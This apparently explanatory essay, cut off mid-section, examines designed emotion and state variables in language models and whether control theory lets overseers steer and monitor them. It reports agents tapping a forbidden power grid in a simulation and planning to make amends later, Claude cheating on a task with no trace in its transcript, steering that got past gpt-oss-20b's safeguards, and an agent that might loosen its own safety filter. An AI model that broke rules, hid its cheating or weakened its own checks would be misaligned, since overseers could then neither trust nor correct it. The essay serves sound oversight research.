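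Another of Williams's tests steers the model toward different personas and measures the same emotion in each. A philosopher persona, for example, should enjoy an abstract debate more than a real estate agent persona would. If the readings change with the persona in this way, Williams would attribute them to a character the model is playing. There is already evidence that models' preferences change with persona. If an overseer set an alarm threshold for "desperate" using the normal assistant character, that threshold might then be wrong after a long, emotional conversation, when the model has drifted along the Assistant Axis.

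## What happens when a designed state variable is added to a language model?

Researchers had to search for the emotion vectors in Claude, and they still disagree about what the vectors represent. Designers can avoid this search by adding a state variable at a place they choose. Some recent systems put it inside the network, where it changes the activations directly. Others keep it in ordinary software outside the network and describe its value in the prompt.

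### Six values inside the model

Reda and El-Metwally (2026), in *A Hormone-Inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer Language Models (HELT)*, built HormoneT5 from T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. T5 has two halves. An encoder turns the input into a list of 512 numbers for each token, and a decoder writes the reply from those lists. HormoneT5 adds a block between them:

1. Six attention heads each collect information from all the tokens and reduce it to one value between 0 and 1. The values are named after dopamine, serotonin, cortisol, oxytocin, adrenaline and endorphins.
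2. A small network expands the six values into a list e of 512 numbers, each between −1 and 1.
3. The block multiplies every token's list h by the same factors, unit by unit:

h becomes h × (1 + αe)

The strength α is a single learned number limited to between 0.1 and 0.5. If a unit's activation is 2.0 and its entry in e is 0.6, an α of 0.5 raises the activation to 2.0 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.6. In training, α settled between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.25, the same unit's activation would rise only to 2.3.

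The model learned the six values from 150 short dialogues in five tones, with one fixed set of targets per tone:

| Tone | Dopamine | Serotonin | Cortisol | Oxytocin | Adrenaline | Endorphins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rude | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sad | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
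| Excited | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Dopamine and endorphins have the same target in every row, and serotonin's is never more than 0.10 away, so an overseer who reads all three learns little more than they would from reading one. The six numbers mostly encode which of five tones the input has.

On average, 85.5% of the predicted values were within 0.15 of their targets, from 78.4% for oxytocin to 91.3% for cortisol. But Reda and El-Metwally expanded the 150 dialogues tenfold before splitting them into training and validation sets, so nearly every validation example probably had a counterpart in the training set. The accuracy may partly reflect memorization.

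In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred HormoneT5's reply to plain T5's in 77% of cases. They rated its emotional appropriateness at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for plain T5. The paper gives the number of raters as 15 in one place and 30 in another. Plain T5 is a weak baseline because HormoneT5 was also trained on dialogues with emotional replies. Isolating the effect of the six values would require training plain T5 on the same dialogues.

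The preference rate fell to 65% when the model had only dopamine, cortisol and oxytocin. Reda and El-Metwally conclude that it needs all six values. But losing adrenaline may be enough to explain the drop, because it is the only value in the table that clearly separates friendly from excited.

No experiment set the values by hand, so we don't know whether lowering cortisol would make a reply calmer. It might not, because the block can't remove what the encoder has detected about the user's tone. Since α is at most 0.5, each factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which can't set a unit to zero or reverse its sign. The decoder still receives the information about tone, and it trained together with the block, so it could have learned to respond to the tone directly. The replies to rude messages in the training data are themselves hostile ("EXCUSE ME?! Don't yell at me!"), and the decoder might still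 write such a reply with cortisol held at zero.

HormoneT5 also processes each input independently, so its values don't persist from one message to the next. Reda and El-Metwally propose averaging each new value with the previous one, but haven't tested this.

### A mood that software maintains

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) is mainly about persistence. The state consists of three numbers, for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). Software stores them outside the model, updates them after each turn and describes them in the next prompt. The language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, stays unchanged.

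At turn t, a sentiment tool produces a reading m(t) from the latest exchange. The simpler update rule moves the state a toward that reading:

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(m(t) − a(t))

The other rule gives the state a velocity u, so that it resists changes of direction:

u(t+1) = μu(t) + (1 − μ)(m(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

The number μ sets the inertia. Suppose the valence starts at 0 and every exchange is scored −0.5. With μ at 0, the valence goes straight to −0.5 and stays there. With μ at 0.8, it moves through −0.10, −0.26, −0.44 and −0.59, and reaches −0.74 on the sixth turn before rising back toward −0.5. Inertia therefore slows the change at first, then makes the valence more negative than the score of any exchange.

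The experiment used a scripted 25-turn conversation about philosophy that turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan ran each condition five times. A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point. Hysteresis is the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve, and a larger area means the state depends more on its past.

| Condition | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
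|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored state, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Stored state, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Stored state, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

The equations imply that, under a constant reading, the state oscillates with a period of about 14 turns when inertia (μ) is 0.8 and about 28 turns when it is 0.95. A full oscillation at the highest setting would take longer than the whole conversation, which may be why too much inertia appeared to leave the state stuck in a bad mood. Subaharan acknowledges that longer dialogues might show an eventual recovery.

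The μ = 0 condition used α = 1, which reduces the simpler rule to a(t+1) = m(t). The state then holds only the previous turn's reading, so memory of anything before that turn can't explain why valence fell and recovered in these runs but stayed near zero in the condition without a stored state.

The conditions also differed in feedback. The stored state went into the prompt, and the sentiment tool then scored text that included the model's own reply. A prompt that described a low mood probably made the model write more gloomily, which lowered the next score. If so, the model did respond to the prompt, but its own writing produced part of the mood curve.

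The sentiment tool, VADER, scores text mostly from a list of words with fixed ratings. It would probably rate the cheerful message about 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol as pleasant, even though the "terrified" reading inside Claude rose with the dose. Recovery and hysteresis also describe only the stored numbers. Subaharan did see differences in the replies' tone when fixing the state at various values, but nobody rated the replies from the 25-turn runs.

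### Does a model follow a state in its prompt?

In *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) tested how well models express an emotion given in different forms. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote sentences from an emotion word, an emoji, numbers for valence, arousal and dominance, or the same three dimensions in words such as "high" and "low". People then saw the emotion in one of these forms and picked the best of four sentences, one generated from each form.

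When people saw the emotion word, they chose the sentence generated from it 61.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 57.5% for LLaMA-3 (chance was 25%). When they saw the three dimensions described in words, the figures were 52.0% and 31.2%. When the dimensions were given as numbers, people matched them to the sentences very poorly. Choudhury and colleagues note that people may have struggled to interpret the numbers, so the models may not account for all of the poor matching. Still, a designer who puts a state in a prompt should probably express it in words.

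A stronger test is whether a described state changes what an agent does. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of a model in a simulation where each had to keep itself powered for 13 turns. The agents could draw on a shared battery, give each other power or tap a forbidden grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes.

Software kept two variables for each agent. "Cortisol" rose when the agent tapped the grid, and "endorphin" rose when it shared power or joined other agents at a discussion table. When a variable rose above a threshold, the software added a sentence to the agent's prompt saying, for instance, that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to correct its mistake. When power was scarce, adding these variables reduced the rate of forbidden taps from 69% to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60% to 13% for Qwen2.5-72B.

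Plain instructions about guilt and morality also helped, sometimes more. This table gives the average number of forbidden taps per simulation:

| Model and resources | Instructions only | State in prompt | State plus memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, scarce | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini, plentiful | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, scarce | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, plentiful | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The memory was a note written after each violation, recording the turn, the cortisol level and the guilt. Without this memory, the state clearly beat plain instructions only for Qwen when power was scarce. When power was plentiful, instructions alone did better for both models.

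Mohammadi and Yavari noticed that agents given only instructions sometimes planned to break the rule and make amends later. The state can't prevent a first violation either, because cortisol rises only afterward. Qwen averaged 3.9 taps with memory, with almost the same number in every run, which would fit four agents that each tapped the grid about once and then stopped.

### Readings from the activity log

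*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software for running an agent over weeks. After each cycle of work, ordinary code uses the agent's activity, not the emotional tone of its text, to compute five values between 0 and 100. Brady chose this design in response to Anthropic's finding that desperation can drive reward hacking, but had no access to the model's activations and doesn't claim to measure them.

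- Desperation rises with failed tools that the agent retries, failed cycles and, above all, finished replies that a safety filter blocks.
- Calm moves 15% of the way toward a target each cycle. The target is normally 85 and drops by 15 for each tool failure and 20 for each rejection.
- Confidence depends on recent success and on whether the agent has stored examples of similar problems.
- Frustration rises with tool failures, failed delegation, replies that the filter sends back for changes, and a shrinking token budget.

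Pressure is a weighted sum of the other four:

pressure = 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm)

After one rejection, the target for calm is 65, but calm drops only from 85 to 82. Desperation can jump at once. On April 5, 2026, a bug made the safety filter reject every reply, even single-word acknowledgments. Desperation rose from 0 to 80 over two cycles, while calm stayed at 83 and pressure reached 50. Brady correctly interprets the gap between desperation and calm as a sign of a sudden fault rather than a long decline.

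In this episode, "replies blocked" would be a more accurate label than "desperation", because 36 of the 50 points of pressure came from a count of blocked replies. The fault was in the filter, and an operator who saw the more accurate label would know sooner to look there.

Brady points out that an agent that works without failures gets good readings whatever is happening inside the model. When Claude cheated on the list-summing task, for example, a log would have contained only successful tool calls. Springdrift's desperation reading would therefore have stayed low, even though this kind of case motivated it.

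The readings appear as one line in the agent's prompt. The agent has seven suggested but optional responses, such as reducing the scope of the task, asking the operator or doing nothing. Brady removed an earlier mechanism that let the readings adjust the safety filter's thresholds, because an agent under pressure might have loosened its own limits. The evidence comes from one agent with one operator, and no test compared the agent's behavior with and without the readings.

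### Steering along three dimensions

A state can also act on the activations of a model that was not trained with it. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with E-STEER, a method that uses valence, arousal and dominance on scales from −10 to 10.

They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts that differed only in the emotion label and passed the activations at layer 17 through a sparse autoencoder. For each dimension, they took the 50 features that changed most and kept the ones that changed consistently. Moving those features by an amount δ and converting the change back into activations gives a direction d. The method rescales it to match the activations h and adds the three results:

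h becomes h + α × (sum over the three dimensions of |h| × (δ / δ_max) × d / |d|)

Here |h| and |d| are lengths. If δ_max is 10, a valence of +3 adds a vector 0.3α times as long as the activations.

Performance usually peaked at moderate settings, but the best setting depended on the task. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy with random sampling was 57.5% at neutral valence and 60.7% at both +3 and +6. An agent built from the same model had its highest overall success rate at a valence of −3, a relative gain of 16.0% over neutral. Its largest relative gain, 28.0%, came at a dominance of +3.

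The risk of unsafe output fell by 52.7% at a valence of −3 and by 68.3% at a dominance of +6. Part of the drop at high dominance may come from refusals, since the model also gave many generic replies saying it couldn't answer. The safety result may not carry over to other models. In gpt-oss-20b, very excited or confident settings could bypass the model's safeguards, even though confidence corresponds to the high dominance that reduced risk here.

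The effects seem to depend on the chosen features. Replacing them with random features reduced the variation in LogiQA results across emotional settings by 70.9%. This is a better control than any in the HormoneT5 study, but it doesn't prove that the features represent emotion, since pairs of prompts with different emotion labels may also differ in other ways. Sun and colleagues also note that the three dimensions aren't fully independent.

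They compared steering with putting numbers in the prompt, using an automatic rater to estimate the emotion of generated stories. The correlations between the requested and estimated values were:

| Method | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Steering | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The model followed the numbers in its prompt fairly well here, better than the results of Choudhury and colleagues would suggest. But the rater's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85 for valence and only 0.55 and 0.51 for the other two dimensions, so both methods may be less precise to a human reader than they appear in the table.

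Results for other small models are less orderly. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered models toward six basic emotions during bargaining, auctions and similar games. The models' choices shifted systematically, but the shifts were often unstable or opposite to those expected in people. In a separate check, they steered one layer at a time and asked the model which emotion it felt. Even at the best steering strength, steering toward fear made "fear" the top answer in only 7 of 88 layers, compared with 29 for anger and happiness.

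### What the model must use, and what an auditor can replay

| Design | Can the model ignore the state? | What an auditor needs to recompute it |
|---|---|---|
| HormoneT5 | It can't skip the multiplication, but the decoder may rely on other information | The input and the weights |
| Subaharan's mood | Yes, it is text in the prompt | The transcript, the sentiment tool and the update rule |
| Cortisol and endorphin | Yes, it is text in the prompt | The list of actions and the rules |
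| Springdrift | Yes, it is text in the prompt | The activity log and the formulas |
| E-STEER | It can't skip the addition | Nothing, if someone recorded the three settings |

HormoneT5 and E-STEER both force a change in the model's activations, but that doesn't guarantee a particular behavior. HormoneT5's decoder could learn to discount the six values during its 50 rounds of training. Qwen3-8B wasn't trained with E-STEER's steering on, so it couldn't learn to discount it, which may be one reason the steering had clear effects. If developers trained a model further with the steering on, it might learn to compensate.

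States outside the model are the easiest to check. Subaharan saved the transcript, the sentiment readings and the state for every turn, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and get the same values without running the language model. An auditor could also recompute HormoneT5's six values, but only by running the network, and would have to study its attention heads to explain why it gave a message a cortisol value of 0.94.

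Springdrift allows the fullest reconstruction. Its records are append-only, so new entries never overwrite old ones, and by default it saves the complete state every five minutes. In one example, Brady used a separate tool to trace a 56-second cycle of six model calls and five tool calls, without access to the running agent. However, during the trial the agent found that some of its cycles were recorded as "pending" with zero tokens, although their tools had run. An auditor who recomputed readings from such incomplete records would get wrong values even if the formulas were correct.

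A designer could combine the two approaches by updating three numbers with Subaharan's written rule and applying them with E-STEER's vectors. An auditor could replay the state, and the model couldn't ignore it as it can ignore a line in the prompt. But the model also couldn't ignore a wrong value. When Springdrift's filter broke, the agent read that its desperation was at 80% and correctly concluded that the filter was at fault. If the software had instead steered the model toward "desperate" at that strength, the bug might have caused the reward hacking that the reading was meant to warn about.

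## What does it mean for a network to be controllable through a few variables?

An overseer can set E-STEER's three numbers exactly, but the model may not behave as the overseer intends. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, has precise terms for what a given set of inputs can achieve.

### Reaching a state and reaching an output

A control system has a state (everything about its present condition that affects its future), inputs that someone chooses, and outputs that someone measures. Four definitions follow from this:

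- The reachable set contains every state that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given start in a given time.
- A system is state controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time.
- It is output controllable if inputs can bring the measured output to any value.
- It is observable if someone who knows the inputs and watches the outputs for a finite time can work out the state.

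A cart on a track is a simple example. Its state has two numbers, position and speed. At each step, the cart's speed is added to its position, and the driver's input u changes the speed:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = (0, 1)

In 1960, Rudolf Kalman published a test for whether linear systems like this one are controllable. A system whose state has n numbers is controllable exactly when the matrix formed from B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions.

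For the cart, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the driver can reach any combination of position and speed. To get from (0, 0) to (5, 2), the driver uses an input of 5 and then −3. Controllability guarantees only that the system can reach a state, not that it can stay there. The cart will move past position 5 because its speed is still 2.

Now suppose the input moves the position directly, so B is (1, 0). Then AB is also (1, 0), the rank is 1, and nothing the driver does affects the speed. From (0, 0), the cart can reach only points of the form (c, 0). The system is still fully output controllable if position is the only output, so someone who checked only the position would wrongly conclude that the driver had complete control.

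Observability also depends on which variable is measured. Two position readings and the known inputs are enough to calculate the cart's speed, but no number of speed readings is enough to calculate its starting position.

### The effort that a target needs

The rank test gives a yes or no answer. To find out how hard a target is to reach, engineers use a matrix called the controllability Gramian. For two steps of the original cart, it is

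W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]

The least effort needed to reach x from a standstill at zero, measured as the sum of the squared inputs, is xᵀW⁻¹x.

| Target (position, speed) | Inputs | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, then 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, then −1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1, then −2 | 5 |

The first and last targets are equally far from zero, but reaching the last takes five times the effort. *Twofold Control* (2026) studies the set of states reachable with an effort of at most 1. For the cart, this set is an ellipse, longest in the direction that takes the least effort. The paper also proves that the set always grows if the controller can choose a good starting state as well as the inputs.

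A system can pass the rank test and still be almost impossible to control. If B is (1, 0.01), the rank is 2, but getting from (0, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps takes an input of −10,000 followed by one of 10,100. A state variable limited to values between 0 and 1 couldn't supply inputs of that size.

The rank test also assumes that the controller can produce any sequence of inputs, which a neural network may not be able to do. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) examined linear systems with 3 to 10 state variables and a single input, all of which pass the test. When the inputs came from a bounded family of simplified neural networks, the states the systems reached never filled more than three dimensions. A modulating network's signals could be limited in the same way, so an auditor who sets the signals by hand may reach states that the network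 never would.

### Why a gain can't go everywhere

The cart's input is added to its state, whereas a gain multiplies it. Consider two units whose activities follow

x(t+1) = gains × x(t)

and start at (1, 1).

| Available control | Points within reach |
|---|---|
| A separate added input for each unit | All |
| One positive gain shared by both units | (c, c) with c above 0 |
| A separate positive gain for each unit | All points with two positive coordinates |

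The units can reach (−1, 1) only if negative gains are allowed, and FiLM's generator often produced them. But no gain can change a unit whose value is zero.

*Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) uses a general form that covers both kinds of control:

dx/dt = f₀(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + g_k(x)u_k

Here f₀ is what the system does without input, and g_i is the direction in which input i pushes it. An ordinary input to a linear system pushes in the same direction everywhere. With a shared gain, the direction is x, so the push is straight toward or away from zero and disappears at zero. Either way, k signals can push in at most k independent directions at any moment. The interval-timing network of Costacurta and colleagues has 100 units and three signals, so its signals can push the activity in at most three of 100 independent directions at a time.

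How much control the signals give also depends on their range. In the simplified version of that network, each signal sets how slowly one pattern fades. Depending on the signal, a pattern that starts at strength 1 can end up anywhere between 0.37 and 1 after 10 units of time. Only the ordinary input can create or strengthen a pattern, so a person who controlled all the signals would decide what the network remembers but not what it learns about.

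A sequence of steps can reach more than a single step. Suppose one signal s sets the strength of two connections, from unit 1 to unit 2 and from unit 2 to unit 3:

x(t+1) = x(t) + s(t) × (0, x₁(t), x₂(t))

From (1, 0, 0), one step with signal s leads to (1, s, 0), so the states reachable in one step form a line. A second step with signal s′ leads to (1, s + s′, s × s′). For example, signals of 1 and then 2 lead to (1, 3, 2). A single signal can therefore reach a two-dimensional region in two steps, because the effect of its second value depends on its first.

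Some points in that plane, such as (1, 0, 1), can't be reached in any number of steps. Getting there would require the signals to add up to zero, but the third unit would then end at minus half the sum of their squares, which can't be positive. Someone who wants to rule out a harmful state therefore has to consider whole sequences of signals, because checking every single setting from the usual starting point would miss the states that only a sequence can reach.

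Engineers call a system bilinear when its controls multiply its state, as they do here. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) shows that an idealized transformer is also bilinear if its inputs follow a normal distribution. Real text doesn't, so this result can't yet be used to calculate which states a language model can reach.

### Prompts and steering reach different states

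The reachable set of a language model depends on whether someone controls it through text or by changing its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can produce. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so they can lead only to separate points in the space of activations. Adding a steering vector moves the activations off one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero.

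The proof assumes smooth activation functions and weights trained from a random initialization, and it ignores the rounding in quantized models. It covers only exact matches between internal states, not outputs. A prompt might still come close to a steered state, and it can produce the same answer as a steering vector through different internal states. If an auditor finds that a steered model behaves badly, users who can only write prompts may or may not be able to cause the same behavior.

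Steering reaches states that prompting doesn't, but it doesn't necessarily control the output better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the two methods on personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Prompting was better overall and about equally good at every level. Steering matched or beat it for some of the broadest targets, but fell further behind as the targets became more specific. A few steering variables may therefore work better for setting a general manner, such as caution, than for enforcing a detailed rule.

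### Measuring what a language model can reach

Nobody can write down a language model's equations in a form that allows a rank test. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's reachable set by sampling instead. It treats a conversation as a control system in which the starting state is the opening of the conversation, the inputs are the user's requests, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as its length.

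First, they estimate which outputs are reachable from one opening. They divide the possible outputs into N categories and ignore any that turn up in less than a share p of samples. To find all the others with confidence 1 − δ, they need at least N samples and at least

m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten possible lengths, 104 samples give 95% confidence of finding every length that occurs at least 5% of the time.

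They then repeat this for many openings and keep only the outputs that were reachable from all of them. The aim is to find the outputs that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. The number of openings must be at least

k = log(ε × δ) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how far the result may overstate the true set. With α at 0.1 and both ε and δ at 0.05, they need 57 openings. The chances of error add up over the openings, so each one needs more than 104 samples. With 194 each, the test takes about 11,000 conversations and has an overall confidence of 92%.

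The team tested three small models, giving each one five examples in the first request and up to five turns to get the answer right. After each turn on the formality task, the user told the model the requested score and the score it had produced. The table shows the share of possible outputs that a model could reach from nearly all openings.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
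| Text with a formality score from 0 to 1 | Below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A sentence with an average word length from 2 to 10 | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or odd number, as requested | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% |

Without the examples, none of the models was fully controllable on formality. Even with the feedback, the formality scores often overshot the target instead of settling on it. Gemma did best at writing strings of 1 to 10 characters, but covered only 80% of the lengths. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models are seldom controllable on simple tasks.

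A model may be able to produce an output but not do so when the user asks for it. A model that wrote formal text when asked for informal text, and vice versa, would still cover the whole range. The team therefore measured accuracy separately. In tests of formality without examples, larger Qwen3 models had a wider controllable range, but the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random. Conversely, SmolLM3 usually gave an even or odd number correctly but failed from too many openings to count as controllable.

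The mathematical guarantees hold for any model if the range of outputs is bounded and the samples are independent, but they apply only to the chosen requests, openings and measure. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompts produced the most and least formal scores, so "uncontrollable" on this task means their standard requests didn't work. The models tested were far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

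The same method would work for a state variable, with its values replacing the requests. For a safety test, Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two categories, safe and unsafe. It then takes 368 samples per opening to find, with 95% confidence, any category that occurs in at least 1% of samples. Finding unsafe replies that occur once in every 10,000 samples would take about 36,900. The goal would also differ from full controllability, because an ideal safety variable would make every useful behavior reachable but keep the unsafe category unreachable at every setting.

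### Mamba, a language model with a persistent state

Mamba is a type of language model that works more like the cart. Each layer has a state h of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) describes two Gramians for a system with fixed A, B and C. The controllability Gramian measures how easily inputs move each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian measures how much each direction contributes to the outputs. Combining the two gives the Hankel singular values, which are large only for directions that inputs move easily and that contribute strongly to the outputs.

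The calculation is easy when A is diagonal, meaning that no component of the state feeds into another. *X-VMamba* (2025) gives the controllability Gramian for one component as b²/(1 − a²), where a is the share of its value that the component keeps at each step and b is the strength of its input. With b at 1, the Gramian is 1.33 for a component that keeps half its value and 50.3 for one that keeps 99%. Given unlimited time, driving the second to a given value takes about 38 times less effort, because small inputs accumulate.

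In Mamba, the matrices change with every token, so this formula doesn't hold exactly. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) explains the Gramians but computes a related quantity, the Influence Score. For each token, the score adds up how strongly a small change in the layer's input at that token would affect the layer's current and later outputs.

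One study compared a model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. On reasoning prompts, the average score for how strongly a model responded to its inputs was 127 for the small model and 214 and 292 for the larger two. Late layers scored 6 to 11 times higher than early ones. The two larger models have the same design but were trained on different data, so size and design alone do not determine how strongly a model responds.

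The score measures influence, which is only part of control. A high score means tokens have large effects on the outputs, but nobody tested whether a user could bring the outputs to a chosen target. The calculation also takes the absolute value of every matrix entry, so influences that cancel in the real model add up in the score. And it treats the matrices as fixed when a token changes, although in Mamba the token helps determine them.

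In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) estimated both Gramians for the newer Mamba-2 by averaging how the model wrote to and read from its state over 4,096 tokens. They warn that the guarantees for fixed linear systems don't carry over, so they checked the results by compressing the state and testing the model.

In a typical part of a layer, the output depends on at least ten directions of the state, even though one direction carries 87% to 93% of the state's energy. That largest direction mostly holds a constant background that differs little between texts, so an overseer who monitored only that direction would miss most of what distinguishes one text from another.

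Shang and colleagues cut the state to half its size, using the Gramians to choose which directions to keep. The models still recalled five-digit numbers from the text 97% as well as before. At a quarter of the size, recall fell to 5% of the original level when every layer kept the same number of directions, but only to 77% when the layers that needed more kept more. Even at that size, an average layer had 32 directions left, far more than the three or six values in the designs with named emotions.

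### Same behavior, different response

Neurons with very different internal properties can behave almost identically, which is known as degeneracy, but still respond differently to the same modulator. This also makes it harder for biologists to control a circuit with a few signals.

This can happen in a network that multiplies its input by two weights in sequence. Network A has weights 2 and 6, and network B has weights 6 and 2, so both turn an input of 1 into 12. If a modulatory signal adds 2 to the first weight, A's output rises to 24 but B's rises only to 16. A behavior that starts at an output of 20 would then occur in A but not in B, and no test of the networks' outputs without the signal could have revealed this difference. The problem also depends on how the signal acts, since doubling the first weight would raise both outputs to 24.

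A small change in one property can also alter the kind of behavior a neuron shows. *Spiking neuromodulation* (Forni and Sepulchre, 2026) analyzes a standard neuron model using linear control theory. Without a certain potassium current, the neuron can't fire below a minimum rate once it starts, but with enough of this current it can fire as slowly as the input requires. The analysis tracks how close the resting neuron is to instability, which indicates how readily it will fire, but it applies only near a steady voltage.

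Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, designed a controller that copes with degeneracy. They simulated the circuits that coordinate a four-legged animal's gait and tried to switch them from gallop to trot without changing the wiring. Each neuron had seven types of ion channel. A fixed rule, such as increasing one type by a set amount, would shift some neurons into the right firing pattern and leave others unchanged.

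Their controller uses feedback from the neuron's current state instead:

1. It combines the strengths of the ion channels into three numbers, which describe the neuron's feedback on fast, slow and very slow timescales. Unlike the individual strengths, these numbers predict how the neuron will fire.
2. It compares them with target values for the wanted firing pattern.
3. It adjusts some of the channels until the three numbers match their targets.

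All neurons have the same targets but need different adjustments to reach them. In the two-weight example, the equivalent would be raising the first weight until the output reaches 24, which takes an increase of 2 in network A and 6 in network B.

The switch from gallop to trot worked in all 200 simulated networks, although channel strengths varied up to fivefold. Fyon and colleagues didn't test a fixed rule on the same networks, and relied on earlier research for the claim that it would fail. Using their controller also requires knowing how each channel affects the three numbers, which is much easier to determine in a model neuron than in a living one.

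The wiring still limited what the controller could achieve. In one version, a single neuron represented each gait. A symmetry argument showed that this network couldn't produce a stable gallop, and twenty simulations from different starting conditions confirmed it. With two neurons for each gait, arranged symmetrically, both gaits became possible. It is therefore worth checking whether a network can produce the wanted behavior before tuning a modulatory signal.

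### One setting, two models

Two language models trained from different random starting points, or on different data, can be degenerate in the same sense. They may score nearly the same on every benchmark and still respond differently to a caution setting of 0.7. Similarly, the networks that Tsuda and colleagues trained on the same two behaviors needed different factors to switch between them.

When replacing a model, it is safer for a developer to specify the desired effect and find the value that achieves it in the new model than to copy the old model's settings. For instance, the target might be that the model asks for confirmation in 99% of test cases that involve deleting files. One model might need a value of 0.6 to reach that target, and another 0.85. If a third model never reaches 99% even at 1, the target is outside its reachable set on those tests, and the developer would have to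 change the model or the way the variable acts on it.

Tuning the value on test cases uses feedback, but only during setup. The chosen value could still be too low for an unfamiliar kind of request or after a long conversation. Adjusting it while the model runs would require a measurement that stays reliable in those conditions.

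## Does reading the state tell an overseer what the model will do?

The value of a state variable might be the measurement an overseer needs while the model runs. If an overseer could tell from a caution reading of 0.3 how the model was about to act, they would rarely need to look at anything else.

### What a short log would offer

A transformer with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers produces about 131,000 activations per token, or 131 million over a text of 1,000 tokens. A state of three numbers, recorded once per reply, adds only one line to a log each time, so people can read it. They can also agree on thresholds in advance, for example that an agent must stop and ask whenever caution drops below 0.4.

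The log would make versions of a model easier to compare. Suppose a developer runs an old and a new version on the same 10,000 requests, and average caution drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The drop would be a reason to delay the release even if no test has failed. After an incident, an investigator could replay the session with the recorded values, then replay it with only the state changed, to find out whether the state caused the incident.

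A state might also reveal something that isn't visible in the text. When steering toward "desperate" made Claude cheat without any sign of it in the transcript, a log of the desperation reading would have recorded the cause.

A forum post, *Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, takes the idea further with an untested design. A language model proposes several thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra output heads rate every thought on a "scorecard" of qualities such as honesty and harmlessness, and a human-written formula combines the ratings into one score. The highest-scoring thought enters the context only if its score is positive. The post claims that training each head to predict one narrow thing would make the system easier to interpret and harder to game.

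### Three conditions

These benefits depend on three conditions. The variable has to mean what its name says. That meaning has to hold in situations that nobody tested. And the model's behavior has to depend on its input only through the variable, which information theory writes as

I(Y; X | S) = 0

Here X is everything the model receives, S is the recorded state, and Y is the behavior the overseer cares about. The left side measures how much reading X would help someone who already knows S predict Y. It equals H(Y | S) − H(Y | X, S), where H is entropy in bits and the bar means "given".

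If the value is zero, the state is sufficient. Two sessions with the same state then have the same chance of going wrong, even if the requests were very different. Random sampling may still make the outcome uncertain, but reading the transcript wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

A full copy of the transcript would satisfy the equation, so sufficiency helps an overseer only if the state is short. But a short state can't be sufficient for everything. Three values between 0 and 1, recorded to two decimals, have about a million combinations, or 20 bits. That isn't enough to identify what the user asked, so it can't determine the wording of the reply. At best, such a state could be sufficient to predict something coarse, such as whether the agent deletes a file without asking.

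### An alarm that is right 15 times in 100

Suppose an agent works through 1,000 sessions while software logs one state variable, called strain.

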